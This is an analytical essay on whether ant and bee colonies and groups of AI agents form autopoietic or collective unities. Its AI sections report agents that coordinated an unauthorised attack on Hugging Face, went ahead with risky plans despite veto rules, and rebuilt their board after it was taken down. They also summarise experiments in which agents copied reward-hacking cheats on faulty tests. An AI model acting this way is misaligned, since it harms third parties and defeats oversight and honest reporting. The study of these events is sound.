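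Not every colony defends itself in this way. *Low levels of nestmate discrimination despite high genetic differentiation* (2010) found little hostility between colonies of pharaoh ants, and two such colonies might merge when they meet. But it is hard to tell what the ants notice. *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants* (2018) points out that an ant that does not attack may have failed to detect a stranger, or may have detected it without reacting visibly.

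In very large colonies, it can also be hard to tell which level is the unity. The American Bee Journal describes an ant colony on the coast of Hokkaido with 306 million workers and more than a million queens in 45,000 connected nests. A single nest and the whole network both have some claim to be the unity, much as a ministry and its government do.

Ants may also accept members that their colony did not produce. Wheeler describes blood-red ants that carry off larvae and pupae from the nests of other species. The captives that survive to adulthood work for the colony that took them. A shared scent can therefore mark an ant as a member without showing where it came from.

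### Keeping the brood warm

Honeybee workers keep the centre of the brood nest at roughly 33 to 36 degrees Celsius in most weather. They warm it by pressing against the brood cells and shivering their flight muscles, and cool it by fanning air through the nest and spreading water to evaporate.

In 2004 Julia Jones and colleagues compared bee colonies whose workers had several fathers with colonies whose workers all had the same father. Nest temperature tended to be steadier in the mixed colonies, partly because workers with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures. If every worker started at the same temperature, hundreds would begin at once, overcool the nest and then all stop. In a mixed colony a few join in at a time, so the nest can stay at a steady temperature without any bee directing the others.

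Jürgen Tautz and colleagues showed in 2003 that the temperature at which brood develop affects how bees behave and learn as adults. They kept pupae in incubators at 32, 34.5 or 36 degrees, then put the young adults into ordinary colonies. Foragers dance to direct other bees to food, and the bees raised at 32 degrees completed only about a fifth as many dance circuits as those raised at 36 degrees. They also did worse in a learning test.

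Adults warm the brood, and the brood become adults that find food and warm later broods. This mutual dependence is better evidence of a unity than a steady temperature alone, which a greenhouse with a thermostat also has. But mutual dependence does not show that the colony marks itself off from its surroundings.

Bees can also raise the temperature of their nest to fight heat-sensitive pathogens. Sgolastra (2025), in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, lists this "social fever" among the ways colonies cope with stress. Workers remove dead or dying nestmates, and some sick workers leave the nest. A colony can survive losing many workers as long as reproduction continues, much as a body can survive losing cells.

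If enough damage accumulates, the colony collapses. As with a cell, biologists can therefore learn what its organisation consists of by finding out which losses destroy it. Sgolastra also hypothesises that resilience increases from cells to individuals to colonies, because each level can absorb small disturbances in the level below. This would be difficult to test, since there is no obvious way to compare losing a tenth of a colony's workers with losing a tenth of a bee's cells.

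### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony reproduces, the old queen leaves with a large share of the workers. The swarm usually settles on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a suitable cavity, such as a hollow tree. The choice proceeds as follows:

1. A scout that finds a site returns and performs a waggle dance, which indicates the site's direction and distance. She dances more for a better site.
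2. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves.
3. Scouts gradually stop dancing, sooner for poor sites. Scouts from rival sites also give dancers a "stop signal", a brief buzz with a butt of the head.
4. When about 20 to 30 scouts are at one site together, they have a quorum. Scouts return to the swarm and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles for take-off.

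In 2004, Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested whether scouts wait for a quorum at one nest site or for all the dancers to agree. They offered each of four swarms a single nest box in one trial and five identical boxes close together in another. The five boxes spread the scouts out, so a quorum took longer to gather at any one of them. Piping and take-off came much later in those trials, although the bees could still dance for the site as before. The sample was small, but each swarm served as its own comparison.

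No scout has to compare all the sites, yet the swarm usually settles on a good one and flies there together. This is good evidence that the swarm can act as a single agent, but poor evidence of production. The swarm decides while hanging on a branch with no comb or brood, so it is producing no new members at the time. Canciani and colleagues note that it needs at least three weeks after settling to produce new workers.

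### How Canciani and colleagues judge colonies

Many biologists describe colonies as self-organised, meaning that order arises from local responses without control from above. Canciani and colleagues think this description is incomplete for the most complex species. They distinguish first-order signals, which are tied to the process they affect, from second-order signals, which come from a source that operates independently of that process and on a different timescale. In their view, second-order signals allow a colony to regulate its members.

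Colonies of *Pheidole* ants can regulate their number of soldiers with only a first-order signal. Soldiers give off a pheromone that makes larvae less likely to become soldiers. If there are too many soldiers, fewer larvae develop into soldiers, and the balance returns over a few generations of workers. The signal is first-order because its strength depends on the number of soldiers, the same quantity it regulates.

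Honeybee workers change jobs as they age. They typically nurse the brood from about day 2 to day 11, do other work in the nest until about day 18, and then forage. Rising levels of a hormone inside each worker drive the change. Foragers also pass on a substance that makes younger workers start foraging later. Both the hormone and this substance are first-order signals. Pheromones from the queen and older brood also slow the change, while one from younger brood speeds it up. Canciani and colleagues call these pheromones second-order signals because neither the queen nor the brood belongs to the groups of workers whose numbers the pheromones affect.

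This regulation may help a colony that has just swarmed. Most of its workers are past the usual age for nursing, but former foragers can become nurses again, and the glands that make food for the brood regrow. Canciani and colleagues suggest that signals from the queen and brood could cause the change.

Workers also determine which larvae become queens, because any fertilised egg can develop into a queen or a worker. If workers provide a large cell and a diet of royal jelly, the larva becomes a queen. If they provide a small cell and ordinary brood food, it becomes a worker. Canciani and colleagues compare the species as follows:

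| Species | What the colony regulates | Main source of the signals | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Workers' jobs, and which larvae become queens | Queen, brood and workers | Regulation by the colony as a whole |
| Common wasp | Which larvae become queens | Mostly the queen | A simpler organisation that depends on the queen |
| *Pheidole* ants | The ratio of soldiers to smaller workers | The soldiers themselves | Feedback without second-order signals |

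This difference matters a great deal when the queen dies. In a common wasp colony, workers start laying eggs, several to a cell. Foraging almost stops and cannibalism begins. In a honeybee colony, workers raise a new queen by enlarging the cells of suitable larvae and feeding the larvae royal jelly. Foraging continues, partly because the brood still give off their signals.

Canciani and colleagues conclude that a honeybee colony has an identity of its own. They regard it as a unity in reproduction and, to some degree, in physiology and development, but they do not claim that it is autopoietic. Arnellos, one of those colleagues, and Bich had earlier argued that autopoiesis requires self-production and built-in instability. Honeybee colonies have a good deal of both, since summer workers live only a few weeks.

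The distinction between the two kinds of signal is less sharp than their argument requires. The amount of brood depends on how many nurses there are to feed it, so the brood's signals are not wholly independent of the workers' jobs. The objection that only bees send the signals, and that no colony beyond them is in control, would apply equally to a human body, in which glands and nerves regulate other organs.

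### Personality, schools and flocks

Biologists often say that a colony has a personality if it consistently behaves differently from other colonies, for instance by defending its nest more fiercely. Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, think this is too easy. The Homeostat, an electronic device built from four linked units, returns to balance after a disturbance. Two Homeostats with different settings would recover at consistently different speeds, so they would have personalities too. Japyassú and colleagues therefore set three requirements:

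1. The colony's social structures, such as foraging trails or groups of scouts, must depend on one another, forming a closure of constraints.
2. The colony must process information at a pace that does not simply follow the contacts between its members.
3. The colony must be able to regulate its own decisions when they are going wrong.

None of the seven cases they examined meets all three requirements, because none meets the third. They argue that honeybee swarms meet the first because rival groups of scouts affect each other through stop signals. Two species of trail-laying ant meet only the second, because a trail lasts longer than any contact between two ants. Pharaoh ants choosing between trails meet the first two, although the paper later describes their trails as barely interacting.

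The paper's verdict on swarms is too generous, because closure of constraints requires each structure to help maintain another, and a stop signal only suppresses a rival scout's dance. The paper also seems to contradict Canciani and colleagues on regulation, but it is mostly about how colonies make choices over minutes or hours, while Canciani and colleagues studied how colony members develop over days and weeks. A honeybee colony may be more tightly integrated in rearing its members than in making decisions.

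Japyassú and colleagues also warn that group behaviour may just reflect the personalities of the members. They cite a study of fish in which individuals' sociability and tendency to explore predicted the structure of the school, which fish led it and how it foraged. Similarly, a flock of starlings can turn together because each bird adjusts to its neighbours.

Fish in a school coordinate their movements, so the school can look like one thing from outside, as an ant colony does. Those movements may depend on one another enough to sustain a pattern, at least for a while. But a school does not rear members or build anything, and fish can usually join or leave it freely. If a predator eats half of them, the survivors may swim closer together, but the school does nothing to replace the rest. An ant queen who loses her workers can repair the colony by rearing more.

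### How far colonies count against Varela

Varela's production argument works poorly for honeybees. A colony transforms eggs into workers and queens, and those workers carry on the process. Rearing new members is also essential to the colony, which would die out within months without it.

A defender could reply that a larva builds its own tissues, while the colony only feeds and warms it. The pupae that became adults in incubators support this. But the same reply would exclude multicellular animals, which Maturana and Varela counted as autopoietic. A body's cells also make their own molecules and arise when other cells divide. The defender would have to explain why feeding and regulating the parts counts as producing them in a body but not in a hive.

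The production argument fits some other colonies better. Wheeler describes amazon ants, which cannot feed themselves or care for their young without workers they kidnap from other species. Their colonies rear some members but, like firms, depend on recruiting others.

The boundary argument is stronger than the production argument. Scent distinguishes members from strangers but does not enclose them. A nest encloses a space, but a forager a kilometre away still belongs to the colony, and a parasitic beetle inside the nest does not. Some colonies also do not make their own enclosure, such as honeybees that nest in a hollow tree.

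Army ants are an exception to the claim that animal societies have no topological boundary. In some species, several hundred thousand workers link their legs to form the walls of a temporary nest, called a bivouac, with the queen and brood inside. The colony reared these workers, and they form the enclosure by holding on to one another, as the six-point test requires. A defender of the claim could point out that the bivouac does not enclose the whole colony, because large raiding parties leave it and are still members while outside. That is fair, but the defender would still be conceding that some animal societies make a topological boundary around at least part of themselves.

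Varela could accept most of this evidence by calling colonies autonomous. In *The Emergent Self* he spoke of "emergent selves" at the "transorganism level", so he did not object to unities larger than an organism. He could still reserve "autopoietic" for systems that enclose all their components. But then his only reason for denying that honeybee colonies are autopoietic would be the boundary argument, and a forager that can find her way home does not need an enclosure to remain a member.

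## What has been observed in groups of AI agents

People design most groups of AI agents, which makes it hard to tell how much of a group's organisation comes from the agents. A group that formed in July 2026 is useful evidence because nobody had planned it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them came to share a message board, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

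*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left most of the reading to other AI agents. They found those agents often unreliable, and they warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. The individual episodes are therefore better evidence than any general impression of coordination.

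### Roles and rules on the message board

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board with a request for help. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

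The agents also developed conventions. On 9 July one of them created a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. Other mailboxes followed, and one agent copied the pattern within minutes of looking at another's. By the end of 13 July about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. The convention spread without orders from a coordinator, because it solved a problem that every reader of the board had.

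Other conventions governed who could do what. An agent could claim a piece of work as its "owner", ask others to wait by posting HOLD, or stop a plan by posting VETO. One team had agreed that only one member, B, should write to a shared store. When the team's file disappeared from the store and B did not answer, another member, D, who had a copy, hesitated to break the rule. D looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D and refrained from writing to the store.

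B's role thus continued in B's absence, much as the role of night nurse continues after a nurse resigns. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the rule about writing acted as a constraint. But the rules often failed. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Some agents found that others had overwritten their work despite a HOLD.

These episodes are good evidence for half of what Varela meant by autonomy, that a system's processes depend on one another to continue. Questions led to answers, which led to assignments, and the results prompted further questions. Two agents also kept a background process running for each other under an agreement they had made.

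The other half of Varela's definition, that the processes mark the system off as a unity, has much less support. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Several agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and one coordinator announced that future go-aheads would need a signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and had signed 429 messages. Signing could have become a boundary if the agents had ignored all unsigned orders. But any newcomer could publish a key under a new name, so the signatures helped the agents tell one another apart without keeping strangers out. Wijk and colleagues describe newcomers who found the board and started work almost at once.

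### Whether the agents acted for the group

Some agents treated what the group expected of them as a reason to act. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task but would give the others useful information. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". Later it tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment, and it apparently decided to go ahead, although it had noted a feeling against it.

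In another case, an agent considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data. It worried that this might be improper, so it asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan, and the first agent dropped it. The vetoing agent had no evident way to stop the email, so its veto worked only because the first agent accepted it.

These cases may not be typical. AI analysts classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each agent. They classed 97 as seeking information about how their tasks were scored, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as helping their peers or the collective. These figures suggest that most of the agents cooperated because each hoped to gain something for itself, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the figures in detail. KAM1196A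 also believed that it had already spoiled its chances at its own task, so it had less to lose by keeping its promise than other agents would have had.

### The disruption of 12 July

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents using the message board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents identified in the analysis as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. The loss was similar to what happens when biologists remove an ant colony's queen or workers to study the colony. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped the agents, but they do not know what it was.

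The group recovered only in part. By 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator, and the remaining agents had taken up a different project and begun using signatures. So the survivors could fill a role and invent new rules. But activity on the board fell sharply, and the group could not replace the agents it had lost. Unlike most ant colonies, it depended on somebody else for every new member, and its numbers had grown on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more sets of agents.

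Outsiders also ended the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day. In the meantime, a later set of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures that the first set had introduced. The convention outlasted many of the agents that had used it because they had left it in writing.

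An earlier episode looks more like regrowth. OpenAI reports that agents in training had built a similar board in May, and that the company took the service carrying it offline on 5 July. The replacement service held none of the old messages, yet agents had built a new board by 8 July. Those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, so they may have learned to do this in training. The founder of the main board was also unaware of another board that agents had started about five hours earlier. It seems that similar agents in similar conditions kept building such boards, which would not mean that the first board had repaired itself.

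### More than an aggregate, less than a corporate agent

The philosopher Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, calls this group "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board on which the agents wrote. He gives four reasons for regarding it as an entity: nobody set it up deliberately, it outlasted individual members, it was one thing with different roles inside it, and its prescriptions gave agents reasons to act. He places it between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent.

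Grinbaum explains the Board using Jean-Pierre Dupuy's idea of self-transcendence, in which individuals produce an order by interacting, and the order then constrains them as if it came from outside. For example, the agents' exchanges produced the rule about who could write to the shared store, and D then hesitated to break it.

The record supports the claim that the Board was more than an aggregate. Its 1,200 agents could hold one another to promises, which they could not have done if they had merely worked side by side. The record also supports the claim that the Board fell short of a corporate agent, at least if such an agent needs a settled way of making decisions. A court or a company has a rule for turning its members' opinions into one decision, whereas a veto on the board counted if somebody posted it in time and the right agent read it. Grinbaum himself notes that the Board had porous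 boundaries and no unified decision procedure.

List and Pettit's three conditions for agency do not include a formal procedure, however, so a looser group might still meet them. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other work and turned to Hugging Face within hours of one agent's discovery there, which looks like a single agent changing its plan. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same model, and they had similar tasks and were reading the same news, so each could have made the same choice on its own. An investigator would have to test which description is better by changing the agents' circumstances and checking whether a model that treats the group as one agent predicts the results, as Jørgensen and colleagues propose.

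The claim that the Board was a single entity is the weakest of the four. Grinbaum compares its autonomy with that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. This comparison weakens the claim, because a market can constrain every trader in it without being autonomous in Varela's sense. Self-transcendence requires only that members produce an order that then affects them, and a group can do this without forming a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

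Grinbaum also warns about how people describe such groups. Within days, journalists were writing of a "swarm" and a "hive mind". He compares this with an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels become a bound group in a single act, by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The transcripts contain no such oath, but he expects people to retell the group's gradual formation as if there had been one, perhaps by treating PHASEONE10841's request for help as the founding moment. Varela similarly said that an observer can mistake a group for one living thing. Such a retelling makes the events easier to follow, but it should not count as evidence that the group is a unity.

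### Measuring whether the whole predicts more than its parts

The July record shows agents depending on one another, but it does not measure how far they worked as a whole. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposed several such measures and tried them on a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low. They cannot talk or see one another's guesses, and they do not know the size of the group.

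Agents that all behave alike do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 243. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, too high. If all ten then guess 24, the total is 240, too low. They could alternate forever, because ten equal whole numbers cannot add up to 243. To reach the target, some agents have to lower their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, occupation, personality and set of values. In the third condition, each agent received a character and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

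One of the measures uses mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be the group's total error in a round, and let Xₖ be the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. The score is:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next one. The second measures how well each agent's guess predicts the group's next error separately, and adds up the results. A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do separately.

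Two invented pairs of agents show how the score behaves:

- Each agent in the first pair errs high or low at random, but in such a way that the two err in the same direction in one round and in opposite directions in the next. Take V to be whether they match. Knowing V now settles V in the next round, which is worth one bit, while either agent's error alone gives no information. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.
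- The second pair always err together, both high in one round and both low in the next. Take V to be the direction of the error. V again predicts its next value perfectly, but so does each agent's own error. The score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for ten such agents it would be 1 − 10 = −9.

The measure therefore gives higher scores to groups whose agents contribute different things and lower scores to groups whose agents duplicate one another. A group whose members all acted alike would score badly, however closely they were bound together. Riedl acknowledges this and adds other tests, including one that measures how well three agents' combined guesses predict the group's next error. The table gives the bias-corrected results, with p-values for the hypothesis that the typical score is zero.

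| Condition | Whole-over-parts score | Prediction from three agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Above zero (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | About zero (p = 0.97) |
| Persona | Above zero (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | About zero (p = 0.85) |
| Persona and thinking about others | Above zero (p = 0.02) | Above zero (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The two tests seem to conflict. Evidence of a whole that exceeds its parts was weakest in the third condition, but only in that condition did the agents' guesses together do much to predict where the group was heading. The penalty for duplication may explain this, because agents that align with one another also carry overlapping information. Riedl found that a third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the alignment was mostly between pairs. The agents in the third condition also differed most consistently from one another, as if they had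 settled into roles.

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate into an integrated group. The result is less useful for judging any particular group, because the evidence appears only when hundreds of groups are pooled. Only about 3.5 per cent of single groups scored significantly higher than scrambled versions of their own data, at a threshold that about 5 per cent would pass by chance. The third condition also did not help the agents win, since success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups did better when their members both shared information and supplied different information, but neither predicted success without the other.

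This kind of unity is close to List and Pettit's, in which a description of the group is justified by what it explains. The game cannot show organisational closure, because the agents affected one another only through a program that added up their guesses and reported the result. Riedl fixed the membership, and the game ended when a group succeeded. He also points out that the same sort of structure arises in much simpler systems and does not imply sophisticated thought.

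GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and far more capable models have since replaced it. Results differed between models even within the study. A small version of Llama mostly failed to get out of the back-and-forth pattern, and Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to fit its own strategy to the group's feedback. We can also infer little about 1,200 agents that can talk from a study of ten that cannot, and Riedl found that each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

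### Whether the spread of conduct shows unity

On the July board, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents and with designs and predictions registered in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent accepted the failure or reported the fault, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

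Agents that worked alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The mark was part of the cause, since copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

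This is strong evidence that agents influence one another, but influence can run in only one direction. In many of the experiments, the "teammate" was an entry that Vaid had planted in a file. The agent that read the entry copied the cheat but could not affect whoever had written the entry. The reader and the file do not sustain each other, so together they are not autonomous in Varela's sense.

Vaid interprets the accepted mark as a group norm, which would make the result more like the July case. But an automatic check assigned the mark, so the approval came from the agents' environment, not from other agents. Warnings from honest agents look more like a group correcting itself. When one cheat was visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But here too, the experimenter had arranged the warnings.

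Agents influenced one another in twelve larger networks, where each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network and marked nothing as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Some of this may reflect shared frustration as well as copying. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, although they had seen no cheating.

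A behaviour can spread back and forth within a group without making the group a unity. The group would be closer to one if the behaviour helped keep its members together. In the networks, cheating did nothing to maintain the links along which it spread, because the experimenter's program decided who saw whose work. The cheating also stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule.

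Another pair of experiments tested whether cheating could survive a change of members. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared, and the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

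On the July board, by contrast, later agents adopted signatures from agents that had stopped running. This was probably because they could still read the earlier messages, whereas the fresh agents in the experiment had only a set of notes. If so, what persists in such a group depends largely on its written record. That fits Luhmann's view that a social system consists of communications better than Maturana's view that it consists of living members. The difficulty Mingers found in Luhmann's view remains, though, because the signatures came back into use only when new agents read the old messages and chose to copy them.

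### Groups that run for longer

The July group and the experimental teams were short-lived. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) reviews several projects in which language-model agents keep lasting memories and share an environment over longer periods. They propose that artificial life researchers study such groups, and compare an agent in a group to a cell in a body, which is complicated inside but acts as a component of something larger.

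In the study *Agents of Chaos*, six agents ran on separate machines and kept their identities and routines in files they could edit. They taught one another ways of working, but also passed on unsafe instructions, and some became confused about identity. Researchers also archived several months of activity and millions of interactions from Moltbook, a social platform mainly for AI agents. The agents there formed communities with local norms and sometimes corrected one another's behaviour without central direction.

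Turnover matters most in TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents have limited resources and eventually die. An agent's knowledge is lost when it dies unless it has taught others or left something behind. Later agents use what earlier ones made. In Spore.fun, agents can also generate descendants that inherit part of their configuration, although the designers built reproduction, mutation and selection into the system.

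These projects show that knowledge and habits can outlast the agents that began them. The same is true of a library, so this is not yet evidence of a unity. Najarro and colleagues cite the 1974 model of a self-repairing ring as an early attempt to build an individual in a computer, and suggest that an individual made of language-model agents might be spread across model weights, memory and tools. But they qualify self-maintenance with "if it occurs" and leave open whether the norms and hierarchies in these groups constrain the members.

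They also argue that such groups are unusually easy to study, because the agents communicate in ordinary language and investigators can ask them what they are doing. But Najarro and colleagues warn that agents' reports about themselves can be false or incomplete, so investigators would have to check the answers against other evidence.

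## How to define a collective agent made of many AI systems

None of the groups of AI agents that researchers have studied made the models and machines it ran on, so none was autopoietic. A definition of a collective agent that required autopoiesis would be consistent, but it would exclude all of these groups and so could not distinguish the coordinated ones from crowds. The weaker criteria do distinguish some groups from others, though which groups qualify often depends on the criterion used.

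An invented example shows where they differ. A parcel company uses AI agents to plan each night's deliveries. At eight o'clock its software starts a coordinating agent, which starts twenty workers, one for each district of the city. All twenty-one run on the same model and share a memory store, where the workers record closed roads and claim vans. The coordinator reads these notes, settles conflicts and asks workers to revise their plans. The company pays for the computing, and its software lets only these twenty-one agents open the store. When the plan is ready, the agents stop and the software wipes the store.

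### Five criteria applied to one group

The group is allopoietic, like the car factory, because it produces a delivery plan. It is not autopoietic, because its model and processors come from outside and no worker helps to make the next coordinator.

The group meets half of the definition of organisational closure, because its processes depend on one another during the night. The workers' notes lead to new assignments, which lead to further notes. But the company's software determines which workers belong to the group, so the group does not mark itself off from its surroundings.

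The group meets List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent. The store represents the state of the roads and the fleet, the company's instruction to deliver every parcel cheaply supplies the motivation, and the group reroutes vans when a bridge closes. If two workers disagree about the bridge, the coordinator decides which note to accept. The agent is still the whole group, because the plan depends on what twenty workers find out. If the coordinator ignored their notes, it would be the real agent and the workers would be its tools.

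To apply the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose, an investigator could double the price of fuel and check whether a model with a single cost-cutting agent predicts the new plan. Suppose it does, and that it also predicts the group's response to road closures and breakdowns. The group then passes, but this does not show that the workers are working together. If c₁ to c₂₀ are the costs of the districts, and no district's plan affects another's costs, then:

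min (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₀) = min c₁ + min c₂ + … + min c₂₀

Twenty planners working independently would therefore produce the same plan as a single agent minimising the total. The one-agent model makes a different prediction only where plans interact, such as when two districts need the same van.

The remaining criterion is the score Riedl uses, which compares how well the group's total error predicts its next total error with how well the members' errors predict it separately. The error here is the number of vans claimed minus the number available. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and equally large on average, that the total error has a correlation of 0.8 from one round to the next, and that each worker's error affects the next round only through the total. A correlation of r then corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information.

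- The total error is worth about 0.74 bits.
- If the workers' errors are unrelated, each has a correlation of 0.8/√20, or about 0.18, with the next total. That is worth 0.023 bits, or 0.47 for all twenty, so the score is 0.74 − 0.47 = 0.27.
- If all the workers make the same error, each is worth 0.74 bits, and the score is 0.74 − 20 × 0.74, or about −14.

The score falls below zero once the correlation between any two workers' errors exceeds about 0.03. Workers that run on one model will probably share some habit, such as claiming too few vans when it rains, so this group will probably score below zero however well the coordinator keeps them working together. Twenty unconnected planners could score 0.27 if their errors were unrelated to one another's and each planner's errors had a correlation of 0.8 from one round to the next. The sign of the score is therefore weak evidence of whether a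 group is a single agent.

### Changing one feature at a time

| Criterion | Original group | No coordinator | Lasting memory | Mixed models | Own successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | No | No | No | No | No |
| Organisational closure | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| List and Pettit's group agency | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-agent causal model | Yes | **Depends on how the workers reason** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
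| Whole-over-parts prediction | No | No | No | **Yes, if errors are almost unrelated** | No |

Without a coordinator, the company's software starts the twenty workers directly. If one worker records that a bridge is open and another records that it is closed, nothing settles which record the group uses. The group no longer has a single view to act on, so it is not a group agent unless the workers adopt a rule for resolving such conflicts.

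The one-agent model may also fail. Suppose two neighbouring districts can share a large van for £100 or use a small van each for £70. A single agent would choose the large van, because two small ones would cost £140. If each district has a separate worker, they may both stay with small vans, because a worker that switched alone would pay £100 instead of £70. But a worker might reason that its neighbour, being a copy with the same information, will make the same choice. It would then compare £50, its half of the large van, with £70 and plan to share. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents dealing with copies of themselves may call for a different notion of rationality.

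**Lasting memory.** If the company stops wiping the store, no verdict changes, but the group agent may now last longer instead of being replaced by a new one each evening, because Tuesday's group still holds the beliefs that Monday's group acquired.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) uses "autopoietic closure" for the point at which an agent's outputs become part of the data that reshapes what the agent runs on. This is much looser than Maturana and Varela's definition, because the agent need not produce a boundary or most of its components. The paper rightly warns that such a loop can become more coherent while outside correction affects it less. For example, a worker might wrongly record that a bridge is too low for vans. Later workers would avoid the bridge, so no van would drive under it and show that the note was wrong.

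**Mixed models.** Workers that run on different models will probably make less similar mistakes, which could raise the whole-over-parts score above zero. The other verdicts stay the same as long as the coordinator keeps the workers together. Without a coordinator, mixing models might divide the group. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent* that copies of one model often make matching choices without communicating, while mixed models tend to form separate communities.

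Suppose that the coordinator, before it stops, starts the next night's coordinator, writes its instructions, decides how many workers it may have and gives it the keys to the store. Each night's work now leads to the next, and the group decides who belongs to it, within the company's limits, so it has organisational closure. Relying on the company's money does not by itself rule out closure. *Dalek* (2026) describes a running machine of roughly this kind, which defines its own members, boundary and history and can distinguish its offspring from itself. The language model is one of its replaceable parts.

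Starting successors does not make the group autopoietic. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* gives the example of a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Nobody considers it autopoietic, because it copies itself without maintaining itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests a further difference between the group and a living thing, because it takes life to require "semantic closure", in which symbols help to build the mechanisms that interpret them. A cell's genes specify parts of the machinery that reads them, whereas the coordinator's instructions are read by a model that somebody else trained.

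### Copies, turnover and shared members

A company in another city may run the same model with the same instructions to plan its own deliveries. Its workers are of the same type as the parcel company's, but the two groups share no store or vans, so they do not form one system. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly argues that two AI systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

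Some theories of AI minds do count minds by type. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the model-persona view, on which a model sustains a character across many conversations and all the activity that shows this character belongs to one mind. On this view, the workers of both companies could be a single mind. The main objection, which the paper also gives, is that no psychological connections link the instances. However strong this objection is against a theory of minds, it rules out counting unconnected copies as a group, because the members of a group have to affect one another.

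An investigator can test whether the workers are connected or merely similar by closing the memory store and giving each worker the same instructions and road reports as before. If they still switch to smaller vans when fuel prices rise, they may be responding alike only because they are similar. If they start double-booking vans, the store was coordinating them. This test also excludes the twenty planners who had never heard of one another, since they have no connection to remove.

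Membership is harder to define when it changes quickly. Suppose that, over an hour, the coordinator replaces each worker every ninety seconds. A list of members would soon be out of date. The store, the coordinator's role and the rule that a van serves one district all last the hour, so it is better to define the group by these and count as a member any agent working under them at the time.

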